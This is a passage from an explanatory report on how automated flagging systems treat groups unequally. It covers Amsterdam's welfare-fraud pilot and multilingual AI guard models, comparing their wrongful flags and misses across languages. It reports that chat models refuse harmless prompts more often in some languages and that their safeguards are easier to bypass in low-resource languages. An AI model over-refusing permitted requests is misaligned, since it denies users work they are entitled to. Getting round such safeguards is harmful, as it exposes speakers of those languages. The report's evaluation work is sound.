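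The city's measure can make a gap in false positive rates look smaller because it divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications had problems. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group in the table, the city's measure would have shown no gap. The false positive rate would still have been about 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants had problem-free applications.

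#### Changing the weights

The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which means counting some past cases more than others. For example, suppose the data included 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom were worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom were. The city could count each of the 40 Western cases as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 non-Western cases as about 0.83, which gives 50 in each group. It could also reweight the problem-free applications so that the 60 Western ones and the 40 non-Western ones count as 50 each. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether an application needs investigation, so the model is less likely to learn to use proxies for nationality.

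After Amsterdam changed its weights in these directions, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags on the test data. Other gaps grew, as expected from the theorems on fairness. The difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened, probably because the model now needed stronger evidence to flag non-Dutch applicants, whose flags had already been more reliable. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city had tried to correct only the nationality disparity.

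People disagreed about whether the city should go ahead. In an account of the project hosted by the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, one critic describes "fundamental [and] unfixable problems" with using the algorithm on real people. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the system could make the process more efficient and remove bias.

#### Three months of real applications

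From June to August 2023, the city scored every new welfare application with the reweighted model. This time investigators acted on the flags. They could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, but investigators were barely more likely to find a real problem than under the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

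Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to the model's training data. More than half of the cases in it were investigation-worthy, so the model scored ordinary applicants too high, and a higher threshold would have helped. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have corrected a pattern specific to past investigations. If foreign applicants looked riskier in those records than they did among new applicants, the correction would have been too strong in live use. The pilot can't test this idea. It also can't show whether caseworkers would have done better in those three months, because the model had completely replaced their initial screening.

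Bank fraud experiments such as FairGBM had made bias look easier to reduce, but Amsterdam's Smart Check also looked much fairer in tests before it failed in live use. If the city had relied on those tests, it would have believed it had solved the problem while the model wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants. One short pilot of one method doesn't prove that training can't remove such a bias, and a city that kept measuring could have adjusted both the weights and the threshold.

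The city could not exactly reproduce how it had split its records for training and testing, and its figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report. Lighthouse Reports judged the results substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

### Benefit claimants and AI users

An AI company would find it much harder to run Amsterdam's test. A benefit agency knows who its claimants are, and Statistics Netherlands could supply students' migration background years after the home visits. An AI company usually doesn't know Nino's nationality, so it could truthfully say, as DUO did, that it does not select on something it does not know. For the same reason, it would struggle to find out whether it flags Georgians more often than other users.

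Investigators can also check benefit claims against facts outside the application, for example by visiting the aunt's flat or reading the bank statements. These checks are fallible, and officials may judge some groups more harshly, but the checks give an agency a way to correct a false flag. A reviewer at an AI company has little beyond the conversation and the account data. If a security tester asks for code that breaks into a server, the reviewer may not be able to tell from the request whether the server's owner agreed.

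The company could still use DWP's method of mixing flagged cases with a random sample of unflagged ones and not telling reviewers which are which. This would help it estimate how much misuse it misses, but reviewers would have to read the conversations of people who aren't suspected of anything.

A claimant who meets the conditions also has a legal right to the benefit, so the agency must justify refusing it. A private company has more freedom to turn customers away, within the limits of consumer and discrimination law. Losing access to Claude rarely leaves someone unable to pay rent, as losing welfare can, although it might for a freelancer like Nino. The Public Law Project obtained DWP's analysis, and Lighthouse Reports obtained Amsterdam's code, through public records requests. Such requests cannot force Anthropic or OpenAI to release how often they flag users of each nationality.

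## How a text classifier comes to flag harmless text in some languages

Anyone can download a public guard model and read how its developers trained it. Such a model receives only text, with no separate field for nationality or language, but it can still flag harmless messages far more often in Hindi than in English.

### From a message to a score

*SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a guard model for English and nine Southeast Asian languages classifies a message. A program first wraps the user's message in fixed instructions, which list the forbidden kinds of content and tell the model to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe". It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of 3,584 numbers for each one. Each of 28 layers of calculation then adjusts a token's numbers according to the tokens before it. The resulting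 numbers are the model's internal features, which can represent that a message concerns explosives, or that its writer wants instructions and not history. The model uses these features to calculate how probable each of 152,064 vocabulary entries is as the next token, and it outputs the most probable one. When nearly all the probability falls on "safe" and "unsafe", the model in effect flags any message for which the probability of "unsafe" is above 50%.

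Language affects a classifier from its first step, which is splitting text into tokens. Tokenizers, the programs that do this, learn their tokens mostly from English, so they split other languages into smaller pieces. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English for the same content. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) measured a 2025 tokenizer from the Chinese Qwen family of models and found that Hindi still needs over four times as many tokens as English. A language's script predicted the gap better than the amount of training text available. Hindi has plenty of text but needs far more tokens than many smaller languages written in Latin letters.

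It is less clear how much this fragmentation harms a classifier's grasp of the text. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) attribute their guard model's weaker results in Icelandic to fragmentation, since the language's complex word forms break into many pieces. But when Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, extended a model's vocabulary so that text in 12 languages took fewer tokens, the model's final internal features often changed little.

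Fragmentation can also cause false positives by increasing the number of tokens in a text. The guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* can check a long document in overlapping windows, and it flags the whole document if it classifies any window as unsafe. Suppose a document takes 1,000 tokens in English and 4,000 in Hindi, and each window holds 1,024 tokens and starts 512 tokens after the previous one. The English version fits into one window, while the Hindi version needs seven. If every window had an independent 2% chance of a false flag, the document's chance would be 2% in English and 13% in Hindi. The real gap would probably be smaller, because the windows overlap and each Hindi window holds less of the document.

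### Learning from translated examples

A guard model learns from labelled examples which features of a text go with the label "unsafe". Few such examples exist outside English, so developers translate English ones and copy the labels. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (*PolyGuard*, 2025) trained a guard model for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples, of which 1.47 million came from a machine-translated English dataset. They had people check 50 examples in each language. The majority verdict on a translation nearly always matched the verdict on its English source, but the checkers agreed only moderately with one another about what was harmful.

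Mistranslation may not be the main problem with translated data. When Kumar and colleagues removed the worst translations from the training data, their models did not reliably improve. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models' answers to the same harmful prompts in ten languages. Some prompts were unusually hard for the models to refuse in a particular language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of that variation, though a few severe mistranslations had large effects.

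Translation also changes tone. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that language models translate terse, slangy requests into clean, formal sentences. A guard trained on requests translated into Hindi this way gets few examples of casual Hindi. If harmful and harmless examples lose their slang to different degrees, the guard can learn to classify requests by their tone instead of their intent.

A prompt written for Americans is still about the same things after someone translates it into Hausa. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Abdullahi and colleagues in which English-centred guard models did much worse once prompts were fully adapted to African languages. The study measured F1, a score that combines precision with the share of harmful texts caught, so the drop could reflect false positives, misses or both. *AfriGuard* (2026) instead starts from scenarios set in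 particular African countries. Its developers generated two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario and had three native speakers label every prompt.

Even a well-trained model can make more errors in some languages when its confidence threshold was chosen using English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models that output decisions with confidence scores. For each model, it used the lowest threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English. The same threshold gave 90% accuracy in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted decisions doubled from 5% to 10%. Confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil, which changing the threshold can't fix. These were not guard models, but a guard model with one threshold for every language runs the same risk.

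### "The weather is nice today"

HaloGuard, which Astroware released in July 2026, shows how training data can create such a bias. Safety classifiers trained only on English missed many harmful prompts in other languages, so in an early design the developers added translations of the harmful prompts, but not of the harmless ones. The resulting model flagged ordinary sentences in non-Latin scripts with near certainty, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

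A classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, whether or not it is relevant to harm. Suppose non-Latin script is 55 times as common among harmful examples as among harmless ones. A classifier that treats script as independent evidence will multiply the odds of harm by 55 for any text in non-Latin script. A sentence that would score 2% in English then scores 53% in Chinese, which is enough for a flag at a threshold of 50%. If the script were equally common among harmful and harmless examples, the ratio would be 1 and the score would stay at 2%. In the early HaloGuard data, the ratio was higher than 55 because translation had added non-Latin text only to the harmful examples.

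To fix this, the developers extended a method they already used to stop the classifier from relying on suspicious words. For every kind of harm in HaloGuard's policy, they generated pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share a topic and much of their vocabulary. For arson, the harmful prompt might be about which accelerant to pour, and the harmless one about how fire investigators detect accelerants. Because "accelerant" appears in both, the model has to learn the difference in intent. The developers translated both prompts in each pair into 46 languages, so every script also appears in both harmful and harmless prompts. They also told the translating model to identify each prompt's tone before translating it and to keep that tone.

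*OMNIGUARD* (2025) similarly balances the data for a classifier that reads a chat model's internal features. Its developers translated 2,800 examples, balanced between harmful and harmless, into 52 languages and 20 ciphers, so even scrambled text is not in itself a sign of danger in this data.

HaloGuard's developers aimed for roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in each language, but in the finished data harmful examples make up only 25% to 36% of each group outside English. The models they used as translators sometimes refused harmful prompts and wrote the refusal in the target language. One refusal in Swahili entered the data as a harmless example. The developers added a filter that drops any output too similar to a set of typical refusals, and a second model that checks whether a harmful translation still asks for the same thing. In a trial with Amharic, this second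 model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Refusals and this second check remove only harmful examples, which lowers their share of the data.

### What the repair left

The results for HaloGuard's two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, show that the repair worked for some languages and not for others:

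| Language group | False positive rate, 0.8B | False positive rate, 4B | Miss rate, 0.8B | Miss rate, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| European/Semitic | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |

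The smaller model flagged more than two thirds of the harmless Indic prompts, about three times the English rate in the same table. The text of *HaloGuard 1.0* instead uses an English rate of 4.3% from seven other benchmarks, which makes the model look 16 times as likely to flag a harmless Indic prompt as a harmless English one. The same comparison makes the rate for Chinese, Japanese and Korean look five times the English rate, although the two are almost identical in the table.

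The larger model wrongly flagged fewer prompts in every group. But its false positive rate fell by a larger proportion in English than in the Indic group, so the Indic rate went from 3.1 to 3.8 times the English rate.

The paper does not list the languages in each row. Its overall false positive rates, 23.9% for the smaller model and 19.2% for the larger, match the average of the rows when each is weighted by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language benchmark that Kumar and colleagues released with their guard model. That benchmark has one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai, so each of the two worst rows probably describes a single language. The student in Dhaka, who might write in Bengali, can't infer much from the Indic row. Nino's Russian is in the European/Semitic group, which had a lower false positive rate than English, but the rate for Russian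 may differ from the group's average.

These percentages don't predict the rates for everyday messages. PolyGuardPrompts is a translation of a safety dataset that includes deliberately tricky prompts, which helps explain why even English has a false positive rate of 22%.

The developers say that the flagging of non-Latin script has fallen but is still the dominant error. Their table suggests a narrower problem. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic all use non-Latin scripts, but the smaller model's false positive rates for those groups are within a percentage point of its English rate. The general tendency to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger has nearly disappeared for those groups, so the false positives in Hindi and Thai need another explanation.

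HaloGuard wrongly flagged more harmless prompts and missed more harmful ones in Hindi and Thai than in English, which means that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap more in those languages. Higher scores across the board could not alone explain both errors, because the model would then miss fewer harmful prompts. HaloGuard sets its thresholds by type of harm, not by language. A higher threshold for Hindi would spare many innocent users, but it would also let through more harmful prompts, which the model already misses more often than in English.

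### Testing the developers' explanation

The developers attribute the errors to thin training data. They write that harmful examples make up the smallest shares of the Indic and Southeast Asian data, that they held the most data out of training for these groups, and that these groups lost the most harmful prompts to refused translations. Their own figures for the training data allow a partial check:

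| Language group | Harmful share of its data | Share of all data | Average share per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Low-resource African | 36.1% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 10.5% | 1.3% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| European/Semitic | 26.7% | 25.0% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 5.2% | 1.7% |

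These figures contradict the first reason. Three groups have smaller shares of harmful examples than the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, yet their false positive rates are close to or below the English rate. A small harmful share should also lead to fewer false positives. The English data has 0.83 harmful examples for every harmless one and the Indic data has only 0.40, so a classifier that learned to use language as evidence would treat Hindi text as more likely to be harmless than English text.

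The total amount of data doesn't explain the difference either, because the average share per language is about the same in every non-English group. If refused translations had removed the most data from the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, those groups should have the smallest harmful shares, unless later balancing hid the loss. The explanation based on held-out data can't be checked, because the paper gives only a range, from 10% for languages with plenty of text to 70% for those with the least, which would hardly include Hindi.

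The African languages would be the best test of what causes the false positives. They are low-resource languages, with little text available for training, but their data have the highest share of harmful text outside English. Switching off the second check for three of them may have contributed to that high share. HaloGuard should do fairly well in Yoruba and Swahili if the false positives came from having too small a share of harmful text, but badly if they came from the underlying model being weaker in some languages. The results don't include any African languages, so they can't show which explanation is right.

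Some evidence suggests that the underlying models contribute. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that ordinary chat models refused harmless prompts more often in an Indic language than in English in all 20 comparisons. The choice of translation model can't be the whole cause, because HaloGuard's developers used one model for the Indic languages, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and another for the Southeast Asian and European languages. But a weak underlying model doesn't always produce a gap. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested another Qwen-based guard whose over-flagging varied between languages no more than expected by chance, though the Hindi text in that test was in Latin letters. The developers could test their explanation by retraining HaloGuard with the same share of harmful examples in every language and checking whether it flags harmless Hindi text less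 often.

### Translating everything into English first

A classifier that receives only English text can't learn to associate a particular script with harm. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a system on this principle. One component detects the language of a message, a second translates it into English if necessary, and a third explains whether the English text is safe and labels it. The system covers 132 languages.

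Upadhayay and Behzadan tested X-Guard on 500 English texts and on translations of them into other languages. In English, it wrongly flagged about 1% of the safe texts and missed 4% of the unsafe ones. In the other languages, it wrongly flagged 23% and missed 35%. The same component labelled the texts in both cases, so nearly all of the difference must come from the language detection and translation before it. The researchers traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. Their translator was originally trained on 50 languages and did much worse on those they added later.

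The test may overstate the problem, because Google translated each text from English into the other language and X-Guard then translated it back, while a real user's message needs only one translation. But real messages contain more slang and local references, which Upadhayay and Behzadan say their system handles poorly.

Translation also changes which languages a classifier handles worst. X-Guard labelled 85% of the Hindi texts and 81% of the Thai ones correctly, but only about 70% of the French and 71% of the Spanish ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that reads each language directly, did better in French (87%) and Spanish (81%) than in Thai (75%) and Hindi (73%). A company that switched from direct reading to translation could improve its service for Hindi speakers and make it worse for French speakers. These figures count both harmless text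 that was flagged and harmful text that was missed, so they don't show which users would be wrongly flagged more often.

Better translators should help. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that translating inputs reduced the differences between languages in systems that pass uncertain decisions on to a person, though those systems were not guard models. A guard model that relies on translation is still limited by the quality of its translator. If a mistranslation turns a harmless idiom into an apparent threat, the classifier receives only the threatening version.

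### Borrowing from related languages

Bansal and Mishra's guard model, CREST, supports 100 languages without translating users' messages, after safety training in only 13. It starts from a model already trained on ordinary text in all 100, which represents similar languages in similar ways. Bansal and Mishra translated one set of prompts into every language, averaged the model's internal features for each language, and used the averages to group the languages into eight clusters. They then trained CREST on translated examples in one or two languages per cluster, relying on the similarity within each cluster for the training to transfer to its other languages.

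Measured by F1, training on one language worked well for others in the same cluster. A version trained only on Hindi scored 86.1% on Sindhi, slightly better than a version trained on Sindhi. Performance was lower across clusters. A version trained on Chinese scored 82.7% on Indic languages, compared with 86.3% for the one trained on Hindi. Georgian was not among the 13 training languages, yet the full model scored 85% in it, close to its 86.3% in English.

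This design can cause errors because a language may resemble its neighbours in general but differ in the slang or idioms that matter for safety. The training data and most of the tests outside English are also machine translations, so the tests can't show how well the model classifies what Georgians actually write. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge this, and CREST did much worse on a benchmark built around local cultures.

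F1 scores are also a poor measure of wrongful flags. For example, a test might have 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of two languages. In the first language, a guard catches 80 harmful prompts and wrongly flags two harmless ones. In the second, it catches 98 and wrongly flags 25. Its F1 is 88% in both, although it is more than twelve times as likely to flag a harmless prompt in the second. CREST's larger version scored 93% on MultiJail, a collection of jailbreak prompts on which a guard that flagged everything would do very well. It scored only 70% on XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts with alarming words.

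The same problem affects *IndicGuard* (2026), which trained a guard model directly on 11 Indic languages and concludes that the model reduces the risk of disproportionate false positives. The model's average F1 was 88%, with little variation between languages, but similar F1 scores can't establish that conclusion without the false positive rate for each language. The conclusion may still be true, and training in the languages themselves is a sensible response to results like HaloGuard's.

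## What tests of guard models across languages find

An F1 score can hide wrongful flags because it combines false positives and misses in one number. A useful test has to count the two separately in each language, and few tests of guard models do. The most complete of those is *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston.

### Five systems in eleven languages

The researchers used HateCheck and its multilingual extension, two public collections of short test sentences that native speakers wrote or checked. For each language they took about 140 examples of implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swearing or open insults. They also took about 900 harmless sentences that resemble hate. Some of these quote a hateful remark to condemn it, some deny a hateful claim, and some only swear for emphasis.

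Sabadin and colleagues ran five systems on these sentences. The simplest, a keyword lexicon, flags any text that contains a word from a list of offensive terms. The second is an older toxicity classifier. The other three are guard models: two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard, with 7 billion. Qwen3Guard labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the researchers counted only "unsafe" as a flag. To save time, they gave the guard models a sample of at least 418 harmless sentences per language.

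In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmless sentences flagged and the second is the percentage of implicit hate missed.

| Language | Lexicon | Toxicity classifier | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 40 / 28 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
| Spanish | 37 / 63 | 56 / 29 | 49 / 19 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
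| Italian | 33 / 75 | 47 / 39 | 49 / 24 | 26 / 11 | 59 / 1 |
| Dutch | 31 / 67 | 39 / 37 | 46 / 26 | 25 / 10 | 59 / 2 |
| German | 31 / 83 | 52 / 40 | 50 / 33 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 44 / 28 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 42 / 25 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 44 / 42 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
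| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

The small Qwen3Guard flagged between 40% and 50% of the harmless sentences in each of the ten languages other than Hindi, and the differences among those ten are no larger than chance would produce. Its miss rate varied much more, from 15% in English to 50% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi. The false positive rates of the two larger guard models also differ between languages by no more than chance would produce, but their miss rates differ by far more.

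PolyGuard comes closest to making both errors in one language, Arabic. It flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, its highest rate in any language, and missed 16% of the Arabic hate speech, almost three times its miss rate in any other language except Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues present this as a double failure. The evidence for the extra misses is good, but the higher false positive rate could be due to chance.

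The toxicity classifier is barely better than chance at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones, and its typical score for a harmless sentence ranges from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. A threshold of 0.5 in every language therefore produces more false positives in Portuguese and more misses in French.

### Hindi in Latin letters

All three guard models flagged the smallest share of harmless sentences in Hindi, but they also missed the largest share of hateful ones. The low false positive rate therefore doesn't show that they treat Hindi speakers best. The Hindi sentences in this collection are in Latin letters, which is how many people type the language online, and the models seem to have understood little of them. A model that can't understand a sentence is less likely to flag it, whether it is harmless or hateful.

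In the most extreme case, the lexicon flagged none of these sentences because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the standard script for Hindi. It therefore had no false positives but missed all of the hate.

A company that audited only its wrongful flags could report this as a success. Yet software can classify these sentences. The toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the hateful ones, and it separated hateful from harmless sentences slightly better in romanised Hindi than in any other language.

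### Why larger models widened the spread

Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often each system gives a randomly chosen hateful sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would get 50%, and the choice of threshold does not affect the result.

The measure averaged 65% across nine of the languages for the small Qwen3Guard, and 81% for both the large Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. With the larger models, it rose only from 55% to 59% in Arabic and stayed at 54% in romanised Hindi. The gap between the best and worst languages widened from 20 percentage points for the small Qwen3Guard to 29 for the large one and 33 for PolyGuard. On a comparable measure, individual native speakers scored 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

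More parameters can help a model draw finer distinctions in the kinds of text it was trained on, but they can't replace missing training examples. Missing examples probably explain the Hindi result. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on Hindi, but most of their training data came from translation programs, which normally produce Hindi in Devanagari.

The lower score in Arabic is harder to explain. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Arabic makes up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's training data, compared with about 2.7% each for Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Yet the large model's ranking score was above 80% in those three languages, so a shortage of safety examples is an unlikely cause. The sentences in different languages are not translations of one another, so the Arabic ones may be harder for some other reason.

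The large Qwen3Guard missed 63% of the Arabic hate speech, compared with 50% for the small one. It also flagged fewer harmless Arabic sentences, 29% compared with 43%. The main difference in Arabic was that the large model flagged less text of both kinds. It was only slightly better at telling hate speech from harmless text.

### Limits of the five-system test

The harmless sentences are designed to resemble hate, so they can show whether a model treats languages differently on hard cases, but not how often it would flag Nino's questions about software. Her Russian is not among the eleven languages tested, and neither is Georgian or Bengali. None of the eleven is a low-resource language, so the test probably understates the largest differences.

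The test also used the guard models to moderate hate speech, which they were not built to do. Their developers trained them to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. Under such a policy, a guard model might reasonably flag a prompt that quotes a racist remark, even if the writer goes on to condemn it.

When native speakers checked the French collection, they judged 55% of the sentences labeled harmless to be hateful. French speakers would therefore agree with many of the flags counted as false positives in French.

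All three authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops software for detecting harmful behaviour online, Harding is a co-founder, and Kingston is an adviser. They argue that detection should be based on what a message does instead of which words it contains, which is one of the approaches Tuteliq uses. They did not test a Tuteliq product, and they published their code and each system's output for every sentence, so others can check the figures. Their conflict of interest is more of a reason to doubt the remedy they propose than the results in the table.

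### What the developers' own tests reveal

The Qwen Team reports a single F1 score per language, which does not separate harmless texts wrongly flagged from harmful texts missed. It gives that score for a strict setting, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose setting, which counts them as safe. Sabadin and colleagues used the loose setting. With the strict setting, the small model would have flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless sentences in ten languages.

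Two scores are enough to put limits on the miss rate. F1 is twice the number of harmful texts caught, divided by the number of texts flagged plus the number that are harmful. The loose setting never flags anything that the strict setting doesn't, and neither can catch more than all the harmful texts. It follows that:

F1(loose) / (2 − F1(loose)) ≤ share caught in the loose setting ≤ F1(loose) / F1(strict)

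On RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity test, the large Qwen3Guard scores 43.5% in Arabic on its loose setting and 88.4% on its strict one. In English it scores 74.8% and 92.1%. These scores imply that the loose setting missed at least 51% of the harmful Arabic prompts and at most 40% of the harmful English ones, which supports the Arabic result from the five-system test. In Russian, where the scores are 68.0% and 91.9%, it missed between 26% and 48%, a range that overlaps too much with the English one to establish a difference. The scores place no useful limit on how often the model flags harmless prompts in any of these languages.

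A single score can even give the opposite impression, that Arabic speakers are slightly better protected than English speakers. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing guard model, gives the large Qwen3Guard a score of 91.1 in Arabic and 89.4 in English, again in the loose setting.

For PolyGuard, Kumar and colleagues mostly compare F1 in English with F1 for all other languages combined. On RTP-LX, PolyGuard scored 91% in English and 83% in the others. They also report the share of harmful texts it caught in several single-language collections, which gives miss rates of 15% in English, 16% in Portuguese, 35% in Ukrainian and 54% in Thai. Google's moderation service missed 58% of the same Thai texts and only 5% of the English ones. The collections differ in more than language, so the Thai texts, which are tweets, may be harder to judge. This part of the test used only harmful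 texts, so it can't measure false positives.

#### A guard that was guessing

Shan and colleagues tested existing guard models on prompts in English and nine languages they group as Southeast Asian, including Chinese. The larger Llama Guard 3 missed 41% of the harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other languages. OpenAI's moderation service missed 40% in English and 71% in the others. The paper doesn't show whether the models wrongly flag Thai or Lao speakers more often, because it reports precision only for all ten languages combined.

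The smaller Llama Guard 3 caught 45% of the harmful prompts in both English and the other languages. Its precision was only 36%, which, given the proportions of harmful and harmless prompts in the test, means it also wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. This is no better than guessing, and because guessing would produce equal catch rates in every language, the matching rates are weak evidence of equal treatment.

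SEALGuard, the guard model that Shan and colleagues built, did far better. Its precision of 98.9% and catch rate of 97.2% imply that it flagged about 0.6% of the harmless prompts. Each language had the same number of prompts, so even if every false positive had been in Thai, the Thai rate would have been only about 6%. HaloGuard flagged more than half of the harmless prompts in its Southeast Asian group. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests, because the harmless prompts in Shan and colleagues' test were ordinary instructions, and SEALGuard had trained on others from the same collection, while HaloGuard's test included deliberately tricky ones. A guard model that has trained on Thai may therefore rarely flag ordinary questions in Thai, even if it would make more mistakes on harder cases.

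OpenAI gives no classification results by language for its open safeguard models. It used exam questions instead, and the larger model answered 85% correctly in Spanish, 80% in Bengali and 60% in Yoruba. Poor comprehension of Yoruba could lead to false positives, misses or both, but the exam scores don't measure either kind of error.

#### The same policy in English and Farsi

In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, tested how guard models judge advice to asylum seekers. Its team wrote 30 scenarios in English, translated them into Farsi and had three chatbots answer both versions. Three guard models then judged the answers against a written policy, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi. A Farsi speaker on the team also judged the answers.

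One of the guard models, based on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, gave yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows how many of the 90 answers in each language broke the policy, according to each judge.

| Judge | English answers | Farsi answers |
|---|---|---|
| Farsi speaker | 2 | 5 |
| Guard model, policy in English | 18 | 11 |
| Guard model, policy in Farsi | 7 | 13 |

The guard model flagged more answers in English than in Farsi when given the English policy, and the reverse when given the Farsi policy. Comparing the totals with the human judgments shows that, under the English policy, at least 16 of its flags on English answers and at least 7 on Farsi answers were wrong. The test can't establish which language fares worse, because the numbers are small and the only human judge was one of the authors. It suggests that a company could change who gets flagged just by translating its policy.

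The other two guard models gave scores. For one of them, Glider, changing only the policy's language moved the score by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot.

Some errors came from confusing the user's words with the chatbot's. In one Farsi scenario, an asylum seeker asks whether the Croatian authorities can make him unlock his phone, and mentions that he might buy a new one. The guard model based on GPT-5-nano flagged the chatbot's answer partly for discussing burner phones and new accounts, and the team found that it had trouble separating the user's message from the chatbot's answer. These guard models were judging chatbots, but a misuse classifier that made the same mistake could flag a user for something the chatbot wrote.

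### Translated tests and native-written tests

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 test collections, 27 of them about safety. Native speakers wrote all the data in only eight of the 37. Two consist entirely of translations from English, two are entirely machine-generated, and the other 25 mix these methods. Only seven of the 27 safety collections focus on low-resource languages.

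Translation lets researchers test the same request in every language, but it can change whether the request is harmful. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali check 945 translated jailbreak prompts from MultiJail, and about 11% had noticeable faults. One translation turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm one. A guard model would be right to allow the translated request, but the test would count that as a miss. The English originals have problems too. A language model rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, and one of the prompts asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

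A translated test also favours models trained on translations. When Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard only on translated data, it scored 85% on their own translated test, compared with 65% for a version trained only on real conversations. On the collections of harmful texts that include the Thai tweets, the version trained on real conversations caught slightly more, 82% compared with 80%.

Tests written by native speakers avoid these problems but make it harder to compare languages. In HateCheck, a French sentence and an Arabic sentence may illustrate the same kind of hate but differ considerably in wording and difficulty. If a model does worse in Arabic, the cause could be either the model or the sentences. Comparing the model with native speakers on the same sentences, as the five-system test does, partly addresses this.

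### Missed harm in low-resource languages

Most research on safety in languages other than English is about harmful content that models and their safeguards fail to stop. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* and found that models are typically safer in English than in other languages. Mustafa and Wu cite work in which chat models produced harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Researchers have also found that some chat models' safeguards are much easier to bypass in low-resource languages.

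For many speakers of other languages, misuse detection may do more harm by missing scams and threats aimed at them than by flagging them too often. But the research can't show that false positives are rare, because few studies test for them. Of the 42 studies with experiments in Krasnodębska and colleagues' review, 33 judged only the model's answers, three judged only prompts and two judged both. A chat model that gives harmful answers in Swahili may be used with a classifier that also flags innocent Swahili speakers. Mustafa and Wu recommend testing for false positives as carefully as for misses.

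Nor do models always fail most in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues based their ten-language comparison on 1.9 million answers from 61 configurations of chat models. They analysed the answers with a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each safe answer as a correct one. In their model, the chance of a safe answer is:

σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

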